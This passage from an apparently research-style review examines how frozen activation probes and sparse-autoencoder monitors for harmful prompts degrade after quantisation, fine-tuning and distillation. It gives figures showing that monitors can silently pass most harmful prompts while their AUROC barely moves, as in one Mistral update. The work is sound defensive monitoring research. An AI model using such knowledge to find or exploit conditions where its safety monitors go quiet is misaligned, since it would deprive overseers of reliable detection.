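The comparison also misses a small loss from not retraining the probes. The successors separated safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than the base models did, which helped the frozen probes. New probes trained on the successors beat the frozen ones on XSTest in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. On OR-Bench, retraining improved scores by up to 0.06, although for one chat model the frozen probe did better than the new one.

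To test whether the safety direction had moved unusually far, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from arbitrary two-way splits of the prompt groups. The other three depended on whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. Distillation rotated the control directions by similar amounts, and the prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in every family. A rotation of 30° to 35° therefore seems to be an ordinary effect of distillation rather than a change specific to the model's representation of harm.

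A probe that reads little more than alarming words might survive updates easily, since every successor model has to represent words. To check for this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the prompt text alone. The best one used short sequences of characters and reached 0.73 on XSTest, 0.15 to 0.20 below the probes. On OR-Bench, the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that merely sound harmful, compared with 59% to 81% of the toxic ones and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. So part of what survived distillation was sensitivity to how harmful a prompt sounds.

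On the distilled models, the same frozen probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts. The probes' AUROC on OR-Bench barely changed, so their scores most likely shifted upwards.

### Why a large rotation can cost little

If the AUROC on the base model is about 0.92, a 30° rotation should lower it by only about 0.03, as in the two-dimensional example. The probes on Tsatsos's distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe achieves, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the cosines of their rotation angles. Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory because it rests on four models and did not hold consistently for the chat models.

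One possible reason is that a trained probe's w does not usually point exactly along the safety direction, because training also accounts for how the activations vary within each class. Suppose w = (1, 0) and the difference between the harmful and benign centres is (2, 0.6). If an update rotates this difference by 33° to (2, −0.6), the gap between the average scores stays at 2, because the change is perpendicular to w.

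### Some concepts and tokens move more than others

Probes can also read properties other than the harmfulness of a request, such as whether a statement is true. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. The direction that separates true from false statements hardly moved. On all six datasets, a truth probe from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B came within four percentage points of the chat model's own probe.

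The refusal direction, which separates requests a model refuses from those it answers, changed much more. Removing the chat model's own refusal direction from its activations cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's refusal direction cut them only to 95%. Du and colleagues' explanation is that models learn truthfulness mostly before post-training, whereas refusal is one of the main things post-training teaches. A probe is probably at greater risk of failing when the update targets the concept it detects.

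Further fine-tuning can rotate safety-related directions more than Tsatsos observed. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that harmfulness directions rotated by an average of 54.4° after training on harmful data. In the two-dimensional example, a rotation of that size would lower the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared the refusal directions in fine-tuned versions of a Llama model, which has about a billion parameters, with the original direction. Cosine similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, which corresponds to rotations from about 80° to none. A result from one fine-tuned version is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both come from the same base model.

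How well a probe transfers between versions of a model also depends on which token it reads. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested probes that distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI, using six base models and their post-trained versions. When the probes read the tokens of the text itself, transfer between versions lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average drop in the upper third of the layers was 0.7 to 1.9. Many probes on the text tokens had perfect scores, which could hide small losses, but the probes for short chat messages had imperfect scores and still lost at most 0.16.

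Tsatsos's prompts had no chat formatting or question after them, so the last eight tokens were part of the request. Deployed models usually receive formatting tokens after the user's text. A probe that reads only the last formatting token may lose more than Tsatsos's results suggest.

### The noise floor of cosine similarity

Researchers often use the cosine similarity between the old and new directions to judge whether an update changed a representation. But they estimate both directions from limited samples of prompts, so the two estimates would differ even if the model had not changed. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) re-estimated refusal directions within the same model by resampling the prompts. Most cosines exceeded 0.9, but in some layers of post-trained Qwen3-8B models they were between 0.7 and 0.8, which is an apparent rotation of 37° to 46° without any update.

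Varshney gives a formula for this effect, based on a classical result in statistics. Suppose a researcher has n harmful and n benign prompts, splits each set in half and estimates the direction once from each half. Let δ be the true distance between the class averages, σ the standard deviation within a class in each dimension, and d the number of dimensions. Each estimate is the true difference plus random error. Because the errors in the two halves are independent, they cancel on average when one multiplies the estimates, leaving δ². They don't cancel in the estimates' lengths, whose average square is δ² + 4dσ²/n. The expected cosine is therefore approximately

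δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n) = 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d and ρ = δ/σ.

This value is the noise floor. It rises with more prompts or better-separated classes, and falls as the number of dimensions grows.

One row of Varshney's simulations uses n = 512, d = 4,096 and ρ = 10. Then κ = 512 × 100 / 4,096 = 12.5, so 4/κ = 0.32 and the noise floor is 1/1.32, or 0.7576. The simulated average was 0.7579. In this setting, two estimates of the same direction would be about 41° apart.

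The floor can be much higher for real safety data. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 prompts per class, Varshney measured values of ρ between 33 and 61, which put the floor between 0.978 and 0.994, so even a high cosine can be evidence of change. After simulated quantisation to 4 bits, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original. Directions computed from two halves of the data within the quantised model had an average cosine of 0.980 with each other. The difference between these two cosines was more than twice the variation between random splits, and Varshney concludes that the direction had rotated. At 8 bits, the cosine with the original was 0.9999, with no detectable movement.

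The same reasoning applies to a published cosine of 0.996 between refusal directions in Llama-2-7B before and after quantisation. Varshney estimates that the floor for 512 prompts per class would be 0.992 or 0.997, depending on how ρ carries over to a larger model. The original study did not report the number of prompts, so readers can't tell whether 0.996 is high or low.

Noise probably explains little of the rotation in Tsatsos's distilled models, because correcting for it changed the cosines by at most 0.03. The scale of the coordinates can matter more, because transformers have a few coordinates with very large values that can dominate the cosine. Without rescaling, the cosine for the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B varied from 0.63 to 0.99 between rounds, so Tsatsos rescaled each coordinate before measuring the angles.

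### What an angle tells a probe's owner

If a rotation is clearly larger than the noise, the update has changed how the model represents a distinction. To estimate how this affects the probe's separation, its owner also needs φ, the angle between w and the old direction. After a rotation by θ, the new direction can lie at any angle from |φ − θ| to φ + θ from w. If nothing else changes, the share of separation the probe keeps is the cosine of that angle divided by cos φ. When φ is 0, this share is cos θ, so the probe keeps 96% after a 17° rotation. When φ is 60°, the same rotation could leave as little as 45% or increase the separation by almost half.

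A small rotation also does not show that the model itself is still safe. *Safety Direction Adapter* found that the cosine between a model's old and new refusal directions was only weakly linked to the loss of safety in its behaviour, and some models with cosines near 1 had still become less safe. Conversely, probes can keep working after a direction has rotated measurably. Duan found that quantisation hardly affected most probes.

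The owner of a probe rarely needs to rely on the angle. Measuring it requires running labelled harmful and benign prompts through the updated model, and the resulting activations are enough to calculate the frozen probe's AUROC directly.

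## Which updates make a frozen probe stale

Fine-tuning often makes a frozen probe stale, while quantisation rarely does. The main evidence comes from Duan, who measured frozen probes before and after twelve updates. Other researchers have found much smaller losses after fine-tuning, so the type of update can't be the only factor.

Quantisation typically cuts each weight from 16 bits to 8 or 4, and some methods also quantise activations. LoRA adapters stay small because each added matrix is the product of two thin ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a typical adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 trainable values, less than 1% of the number in the full matrix. QLoRA trains the same kind of adapter on a model already quantised to 4 bits.

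### Twelve updates to two models

Duan used two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained linear probes to detect four properties:

- Harmfulness: whether a prompt is harmful.
- High stakes: whether a prompt describes a high-stakes situation. These prompts are synthetic, with low-stakes and high-stakes versions of the same topics.
- Privacy: whether a text contains personal information.
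- Refusal: whether an XSTest prompt is unsafe or only resembles an unsafe one.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation. Six came from three LoRA adapters, for general instructions, safety behaviour and removing personal information from text. Duan tested each adapter both as a separate add-on and merged into the model's weights. The last was a QLoRA adapter for safety behaviour.

The probes read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five probes per layer on different random subsets of the data. Each combination of model, property, update, layer and probe is one cell. Of 2,880 possible cells, Duan evaluated 2,520, because three of the quantised versions were not publicly available for Gemma. Every probe started with an AUROC of at least 0.75. A fall of 0.05 or more counts as a big drop, and a probe that ends below 0.70 counts as unusable.

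| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

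In total, quantisation caused big drops in 16 of 840 cells (1.9%) and fine-tuning in 752 of 1,680 (45%). The contrast holds for any limit from 0.03 to 0.07, with the rate staying below 7% for quantisation and above 35% for every type of fine-tuning. Duan's explanation is that quantisation methods are designed to preserve what a model computes, which in practice also leaves its activations nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

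Almost exactly the same probes failed whether the adapter was kept separate or merged into the model. The damage therefore comes from the trained weights, and developers can't avoid it by serving the adapter separately.

Whether QLoRA is worse than LoRA is less clear. Duan's QLoRA adapter covered only safety behaviour, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of training. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) repeated part of the test with XSTest probes on the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The probes lost an average of 0.080 to 0.098 AUROC on the 3B model and 0.048 to 0.081 on the 7B model. QLoRA was not consistently worse, and the largest loss on the 7B model came from LoRA.

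Their results also suggest that quantisation is riskier for small models. It reduced the probes' performance by at most 0.003 on the 7B model but by 0.023 to 0.036 on the 3B model, mostly because of one layer. Other forms of compression may do more harm. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, cite a test in which pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, reduced the share of prompts that a frozen probe flagged.

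### The kind of training

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, seems to affect probes more than later stages of training. Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning alone barely changed the base models' activations, which had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the originals, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. Shire and Kim tested four steps that came after supervised fine-tuning in the post-training of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, and none changed a frozen probe's AUROC by more than 0.001. They also describe a parallel study in which most of the gap between frozen and retrained probes appeared at the supervised stage.

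The training data also matter. Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B on general instructions (the Alpaca dataset) and on safety data (PKU-SafeRLHF), among others. After 400 steps, the safety adapter had moved the average benign activation about one and a half times as far as the general adapter had. This movement was also more closely aligned with the probe's direction, so the shift along that direction was more than 20 times as large as with the general adapter.

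### Why some properties are more fragile

Results differed greatly between the four properties in Duan's benchmark under the same updates. The table covers all 630 cells for each property, including the quantisation cells.

| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
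| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

A third of these cells involve quantisation, which caused only 16 big drops, so the rates for fine-tuning alone are higher. At least 82% of the privacy cells had a big drop after fine-tuning, compared with at most 12% of the refusal cells. Privacy probes also account for 179 of the 231 unusable cells.

Part of the difference comes from the AUROC scale, which compresses losses near 1. If scores follow normal distributions, losing a fifth of the separation between the classes would lower AUROC by 0.053 for a typical privacy probe but only 0.018 for a typical refusal probe. Converting the medians in the table into separation gives rough losses of 31% for privacy, 12% for harmfulness and high stakes, and 8% for refusal. Privacy probes are still the most fragile by a wide margin, but the order of the other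 three is less certain.

A small drop in AUROC can also hide a larger loss at the strict thresholds operators prefer. For harmfulness probes, the median drop in AUROC was only 0.024, but the median drop in the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate was 10 percentage points.

Duan offers two possible reasons why privacy probes are fragile. First, personal details are narrow, surface-level features, and a model may represent them along directions with little variation, which fine-tuning can easily displace. Second, two of the seven fine-tuning updates specifically changed how the model handles personal information.

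The second reason doesn't seem to be the main one. In a smaller set of tests with three fine-tuning updates, privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC whichever update Duan applied. Harmfulness probes fit this reason better, since they lost AUROC mainly after safety training and only 0.017 after privacy training. But refusal probes mostly kept working, although three of the seven updates trained safety behaviour. An update that targets a property makes its probe more likely to fail, but not certain to.

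A direction can go on separating safe prompts from unsafe ones after it has stopped controlling refusals, so the stability of the refusal probes is consistent with the large changes in the refusal direction that Du and colleagues found after post-training. Duan tested whether an old probe still separated the prompts, while Du and colleagues tested whether the old direction still controlled the new model's answers.

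### Drift and erasure

Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells to find out whether fine-tuning had erased the properties or only moved them to other directions (drift). The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUROC the frozen ones had lost. For example, if a frozen probe had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a typical new one would reach about 0.948.

This is strong evidence for drift, though half of the 42 cells recovered less than the median, and a new probe may match the old one's AUROC by relying on different cues. Erasure can happen, as in Dingeto's small models, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't seem to cause it often.

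Duan also checked whether the damage came from one unlucky training run. Three independently trained safety adapters produced similar results, with median changes in AUROC that differed by at most 0.024.

### Why other probes survived

Tsatsos's probes still worked after distillation on about 800,000 samples, while those of Bakker and Louizos lost much more performance after their models were trained on a few hundred. So the amount of training data doesn't determine the damage. Shire and Kim also found little loss of AUROC in 18 tests on publicly released updates, and none of the probes they tested was stale by Duan's criteria.

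| Study | Models | Updates | What the probes read | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | 2B and 7B | LoRA and QLoRA | Last token, six fixed layers | Big drops in 45% of cells |
| Bakker and Louizos | 3B and 7B | LoRA and QLoRA for refusals | Six fixed layers | Average losses of 0.048 to 0.098 |
| Tsatsos | 7B to 32B | Distillation and chat training | Average of last eight tokens, best layer | Largest loss 0.015 |
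| Shire and Kim | Mostly 7B to 9B | Released successors | Average over the request, best layer | Largest loss 0.006 |

Model size explains some of the gap. In all four settings that Bakker and Louizos compared, the probes lost more on the 3B model than on the 7B model. But even on the 7B model, their probes lost much more than probes on models of similar size in Tsatsos's study.

A probe's stability also depends on the property it detects. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, the dataset Duan used for refusal probes, which were the most stable of the four types. Comparing Tsatsos's result with Duan's overall rate therefore exaggerates their disagreement. But using XSTest doesn't guarantee a stable probe. Bakker and Louizos also used it, on one of the models Duan tested, and still found substantial losses.

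The position of the token a probe reads is another plausible cause. In Laubrock's experiments, probes transferred less well at the last token of the prompt than on the text itself. Duan's probes read that last token, while Tsatsos and Shire and Kim averaged over several tokens of the request. But the truth probes of Du and colleagues also read only the last token, and they still worked after post-training. Reading the model's response instead of the prompt doesn't solve the problem. In 12 cells where Duan compared the two, probes on the response lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

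The choice of layer and how developers fit the probe could matter too. Shire and Kim used the layer and regularisation strength that worked best on the original model. Regularisation penalises large probe weights, which discourages a probe from relying on small details of the activations. At other layers, the largest loss rose from 0.006 to 0.106. With the much weaker default regularisation of a common software library, it reached 0.157. But large losses were rare, and with the chosen regularisation only 2 of 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer met either of Duan's criteria for failure. Tsatsos's probes did well with the default regularisation.

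Shire and Kim's own LoRA adapters are perhaps the most useful comparison, because they had the same rank as Duan's and two of the three training datasets concerned safety. None of the nine adapters made the probe stale on average at the chosen layer. Since the updates were so similar, Shire and Kim's better results are probably partly due to how the probes read the model. The studies also used different models and prompts, and none of them separates all these factors.

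This gives operators some reason to choose the layer by testing, regularise strongly and, except for long documents, average over the tokens of a request.

### Dictionaries of internal features

Developers can also monitor a model with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of vectors from a large dictionary:

x ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here c is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is how strongly that feature is active. Features often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Python programming, and only a few are active at a time. The autoencoder finds the active features by computing a linear score for every feature and keeping the highest ones. A frozen sparse autoencoder therefore works much like tens of thousands of frozen probes, which raises the same question of whether it still works after the model is fine-tuned.

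The first tests, in 2024, were encouraging. Researchers used a dictionary from the base version of Mistral-7B to reconstruct the chat version's activations. According to Tsatsos, the chat model kept 98.85% of its next-word prediction performance when it ran on these reconstructions. A dictionary from the chat model itself gave 99.01%. The researchers had to exclude tokens with extremely large activations, fewer than 1% of the total, because the base dictionary reconstructed them badly.

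The exception was Gemma v1 2B, whose base dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly, apparently because chat training had changed the weights by an unusually large amount. There was a similar contrast in a follow-up experiment after further fine-tuning. Individual features were active on nearly the same text as before in a version of Mistral-7B for mathematics, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the correlation was only 0.39 in a version of Gemma v1 2B for Python code.

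More recent work suggests that good reconstruction can hide changes in individual features. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, then applied the dictionaries to the chat versions. Switching from ordinary web text to chat conversations increased the unexplained part of the activations by about 5%, more than the further 2% to 3% added by switching from the base model to the chat model.

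Galichin and colleagues think the dictionary's features remain useful after fine-tuning but become active on different text or with different strength, which they call "feature drift." To test this, they selected the tokens whose activations had changed most between the two models, about 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the base dictionary still captured much of what was new in the chat model's activations, but the features active in both models made up only 10% to 50% of those active in either. If each model had 100 active features, the two would share between 18 and 67.

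Refusal in Gemma-2-2B shows why this matters for monitoring. Galichin and colleagues compared the base model with the chat model, listing for each model the 64 features that harmful prompts activated most relative to harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. The team then combined each list into a single direction and removed it from the chat model's activations. The share of safe answers to harmful prompts fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's list, but only to about 70% with the base model's list.

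A monitor built on the base model's list would therefore miss most of the features that harmful prompts activate in the chat model, even though the dictionary still reconstructs the chat model's activations well. Some of the mismatch may come from the prompt format, because the researchers took activations at a line break in the base model and at the end of the chat template in the chat model.

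## How small drifts become a sudden failure

Most studies of frozen probes report AUROC, but an operator runs a monitor at a single threshold. Developers usually set that threshold far into the upper tail of the benign scores to keep false alarms rare. With the threshold there, a small shift in all the scores can multiply false alarms or leave the monitor flagging almost nothing, while AUROC stays the same.

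### What a small shift does in the tail

Suppose a monitor's benign scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold at 2.326 then flags 1% of benign prompts. If an update raises every score by s, a benign prompt triggers an alarm whenever its old score was above 2.326 − s, so the new false-positive rate is

1 − Φ(2.326 − s),

with Φ defined as before. In the table, harmful scores have the same standard deviation and a mean of 2.8, which gives an AUROC of 0.976 in every row.

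| Shift in every score | False-positive rate | False alarms per million benign prompts | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 440 | 30% |
| −0.5 | 0.24% | 2,400 | 49% |
| 0 | 1% | 10,000 | 68% |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 34,000 | 83% |
| +1 | 9.2% | 92,000 | 93% |
| +2 | 37% | 370,000 | 99% |

The formula is smooth, so an arbitrarily small shift never causes a jump, but the alarm rate climbs faster as the shift grows. The first shift of half a standard deviation adds 2.4 percentage points, the next adds 5.8 and the one after that adds 11.2. Because developers release each update all at once, operators can see the rate go from 1% one day to 9% the next. Limited staff also create a cutoff. A team that can review 20,000 alarms per million prompts can keep up with shifts of up to 0.27 standard deviations, but not larger ones.

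A downward shift is harder to notice. If 100 prompts in a million are harmful, a shift of −1 cuts alarms from about 10,000 to about 470, and the monitor catches 30 harmful prompts instead of 68. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 0.7% to about 6%, so an operator who looks only at the alarms might conclude that the monitor has improved.

Strict thresholds are the most sensitive to drift. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies the false-positive rate by 5 if the target was 5%, by 9 if it was 1%, and by 18 if it was 0.1%.

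### Eighteen frozen thresholds

Shire and Kim measured how far real updates move the operating point. Their probes kept almost all of their AUROC, so any damage had to appear at the threshold. They tested 16 public updates of open models with at most 9 billion parameters, including two of the updates on two datasets each, for a total of 18 cases.

For each case, they trained a linear probe on the old model's activations, averaged over each prompt's tokens. They set the threshold to flag 1% of 1,000 or 5,000 benign prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to the new model. They repeated this with five versions of each probe and 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.

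Shire and Kim say a monitor "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles, meaning it now flags benign prompts it used to pass. It "fails open" if the rate falls by half or more, meaning it has become more permissive. The table shows eight of the 18 cases. "Ratio" is the new false-positive rate divided by the old one.

| Update | Dataset | Ratio | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
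| Mistral-7B, base to chat v0.1 | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 0.396 to 0.791 | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B, base to chat v0.1 | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 0.713 to 0.894 | 0.970 to 0.967 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 0.413 to 0.681 | 0.920 to 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 0.710 to 0.898 | 0.973 to 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.420 to 0.570 | 0.916 to 0.916 |
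| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.371 to 0.427 | 0.909 to 0.913 |
| Qwen2-7B chat to Qwen2.5-7B chat | WildGuardMix | 1.0 | 0.743 to 0.697 | 0.979 to 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 0.738 to 0.365 | 0.978 to 0.973 |

In the case with the largest rise, the false-positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio of 17.4 is higher than 15.12/1.01 because it averages the ratios from the random divisions.) An operator who expected 10,000 false alarms per million benign prompts would have received about 151,000. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that case, and it did not rise or fall by more in any other case.

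Ten of the 18 monitors failed closed, one failed open and seven stayed between the two limits. The true-positive rate rose in all ten that failed closed. These monitors could still detect harm, but they behaved as if someone had lowered the threshold without telling the operator.

Safe prompts that merely sound harmful accounted for many of the added false alarms, presumably because their scores were already close to the threshold. At one middle layer of Mistral-7B, the frozen probe flagged 5% of the safe prompts in XSTest before chat training and 48% afterwards. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-alarm rate rose by a factor of only 1.2 on ordinary benign prompts, but by 2.2 on XSTest's safe prompts. Tests on benign prompts could miss such a change if few of the prompts are borderline.

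Shire and Kim ruled out two simple explanations. Running the same weights on a different type of graphics processor changed the false-positive rate by less than 0.3%, so hardware was not responsible. The problem is also not limited to linear probes, because the linear probe failed closed in eight of the first nine cases and a small neural network used in its place failed closed in seven.

A threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 prompts depends on about ten of them, so chance alone gives its true false-positive rate a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Shire and Kim therefore tested whether the frozen threshold missed its target by more than it already did on the old model. At the 1% target, it clearly did for only two of the seven updates tested on Aegis, those of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. At a 5% target, where the threshold depends on more prompts, it did for six of the seven.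 So at 1%, a twofold or threefold rise in the false-positive rate is not much larger than the error an operator already accepts by setting a threshold on 1,000 prompts, but a 15-fold rise is far larger.

With the target loosened from 1% to 5%, five monitors failed closed instead of ten, which is consistent with the arithmetic of the tail. The five that no longer counted as failing closed had ratios of 2.1 to 3.2 at the 1% target and 1.6 to 1.8 at the 5% target.

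### When the direction of failure changes

The first nine cases mostly compared base models with their chat versions, and eight of them failed closed. The other nine mostly started from chat models or from partway through post-training, and only three of them failed. The prompts also differed, with raw text in the first group and mostly a chat template in the second. Either the step from base to chat model or the prompt format could explain why the first group failed more often, and the design can't separate the two.

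*The Base Case*, an anonymous October 2026 submission that Shire and Kim summarise, gives the conclusion some independent support. It tested probes from several training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B at a threshold set for 5% false positives. The rankings held up, but the threshold drifted. It drifted less after updates to an already post-trained model than after updates to the base model.

The same update can push a monitor in either direction, depending on what the monitor reads. When Shire and Kim moved the probes from the average over the user's message to the last token of the chat template, no monitor in the second group failed closed. The ratio fell from 2.3 to 0.495 for the update from Llama-3-8B chat to Llama-3.1-8B chat, and from 1.0 to 0.24 for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. The layer and the strength of regularisation could change too, so the token position may not be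 the whole cause. An operator can't assume that their own monitor will err in the same direction as one in a published result for the same update.

### Two numbers that explain most of the change

A shift is only part of what an update does to the benign scores. It can also spread them out or pull them together. Shire and Kim's two-moment model combines both effects. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities afterwards. The model turns each old score into a predicted new one:

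predicted score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀.

The predicted false-positive rate is the share of predicted scores at or above the old threshold. The model uses the actual old scores, so they need not be normally distributed, but it relies on their distribution keeping its shape.

For example, an update might change the mean of the scores on benign prompts from 0 to 0.5 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.25. A benign prompt that scored 1.6 would then score 0.5 + 1.6 × 1.25 = 2.5, which is above the threshold of 2.326. If the scores are normally distributed, the shift alone would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.4%, and the wider spread alone would raise it to 3.1%. Together they would raise it to 7.2%, because the shift moves more prompts close to the threshold and the wider spread then raises the highest scores further.

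Before scoring the second group of updates, Shire and Kim committed to tests of the model on 63 combinations of update and layer. The full model predicted the change in rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of them, and a version with only the shift did so in 73%. Many of these predictions were easy because the rate had barely moved. Among the 22 combinations where the rate had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model succeeded in 77% and the shift-only version in 41%. In the first group, the corresponding figures were 86% and 27%.

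So most of these updates shifted and stretched the benign scores but barely changed the shape of their distribution. Predicting an update's effect this way requires benign scores from the updated model, so it can't be done in advance. But collecting those scores requires no harmful examples or new labels, so checking an update can take little work.

The shift along the probe's direction can be a tiny part of the activations' total movement. In Shire and Kim's own fine-tuning runs on two safety datasets, the average benign activation moved at an angle of 87–88° to that direction, yet the true-positive rate at the old threshold rose by 10 to 38 percentage points. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would typically be even closer to a right angle, at about 89.3°. With general instruction data, the true-positive rate rose by only 3 to 4 points.

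### The monitor that went quiet

The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 was the only one of the 18 cases to fail open. The monitor flagged 73.8% of harmful prompts before the update and 36.5% after it. Its false-positive rate fell to about one eighteenth of its previous level, and its AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.973.

A single downward shift in the scores would account for nearly all of this. If the scores are normally distributed with equal and unchanged spread, a drop of 0.94 standard deviations produces the observed fall in the false-positive rate. The same drop would reduce the true-positive rate from 73.8% to about 38%, close to the measured value.

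This release changed the model's design as well as its weights. It dropped the 4,096-token sliding window and raised the base of the rotary position encoding from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Rotary encoding rotates different pairs of numbers in a query or key at different speeds, and a higher base slows most of them, which helps with long texts. The middle pair slows from 0.01 to 0.001 radians per token, so its rotation differs by about 6° instead of 57° between two tokens 100 positions apart. The change can therefore affect attention even on a short prompt.

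Another comparison suggests that the new encoding was not the main cause. The Mistral-7B base model went through the same two design changes between v0.1 and v0.2, but its false-positive rate at the chosen layer changed by a factor of only 1.01. The window could not have mattered in that test, because Shire and Kim cut every prompt to 512 tokens. If changing the rotary base were enough to stop a probe from firing, it should have affected the base model's probe too. The different chat training of the two instruct models is a more likely explanation. However, the tests used different datasets and prompt formats, and at another layer the base model's rate rose by a factor of 2.9.

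Three other updates changed the rotary scaling, the factors that slow some or all of the rotations so that a model can handle longer texts. The table compares these updates with the Mistral releases and with the one chat model update that kept the same position encoding.

| New version | Change to position encoding | Ratio of false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B to 3.1, base | Scaling added | 3.2 |
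| Llama-3-8B to 3.1, chat | Scaling added | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, chat | New scaling factors | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2, chat | Higher rotary base, no sliding window | 0.055 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2, base | Higher rotary base, no sliding window | 1.0 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, chat | None | 1.0 |

Three of the five versions with a new position encoding failed, while the version without one did not. Six updates are far too few to establish a link, and the Llama chat models also received a new default system message. A new position encoding isn't enough to make a monitor fail, since two of the five monitors kept an acceptable false-positive rate. Monitors can also fail without one, since the largest failure came from chat training that left the encoding unchanged.

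The Llama base models also show that a general measure of similarity can miss changes that affect a monitor. Centred kernel alignment compares two models' activations on the same prompts and equals 1 when the activations differ only by rotation, shift and overall scale. It was at least 0.993 at every layer tested in these two models, yet the false-positive rate more than tripled.

### A cliff in simulated drift

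Real updates seem to damage the operating point more readily than the ranking, but one simulation found that the ranking can collapse too. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear toxicity classifier on embeddings from two small Qwen models, then artificially altered the embeddings. AUROC fell by less than 5% when the noise level σ was below 0.01, but above 0.02 the classifier performed close to chance. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator tracking confidence would have seen little sign of the failure.

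In Sahoo and colleagues' formula, a noise level of 0.02 turns the embedding by roughly 31°, not the 1° or so that they state. The formula adds independent noise to each of 896 or more coordinates of a vector of length 1, so the noise vector has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6. The 1° figure therefore makes the classifier look much more fragile than the formula implies.

It is also hard to explain why AUROC falls so sharply. If scores follow normal distributions, noise that lowers AUROC from 0.85 to 0.81 at σ = 0.01 should lower it to about 0.69 at σ = 0.028, but Sahoo and colleagues measured 0.50. They report a similar collapse when every embedding moves in the same direction, although such a shift adds nearly the same amount to every linear score and should barely affect the ranking.

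Even without these puzzles, the experiment would be weak evidence about actual updates. Independent noise moves each prompt differently and so scrambles the ranking, whereas the updates that Shire and Kim tested mostly moved benign prompts together. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may produce a different kind of drift.

### Whether successive updates add up

More training does not always mean more drift. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B and measured the frozen monitor after 25, 100 and 400 steps. The table gives the typical factor by which the false-positive rate missed its 1% target, averaged over layers.

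| Training data | 25 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
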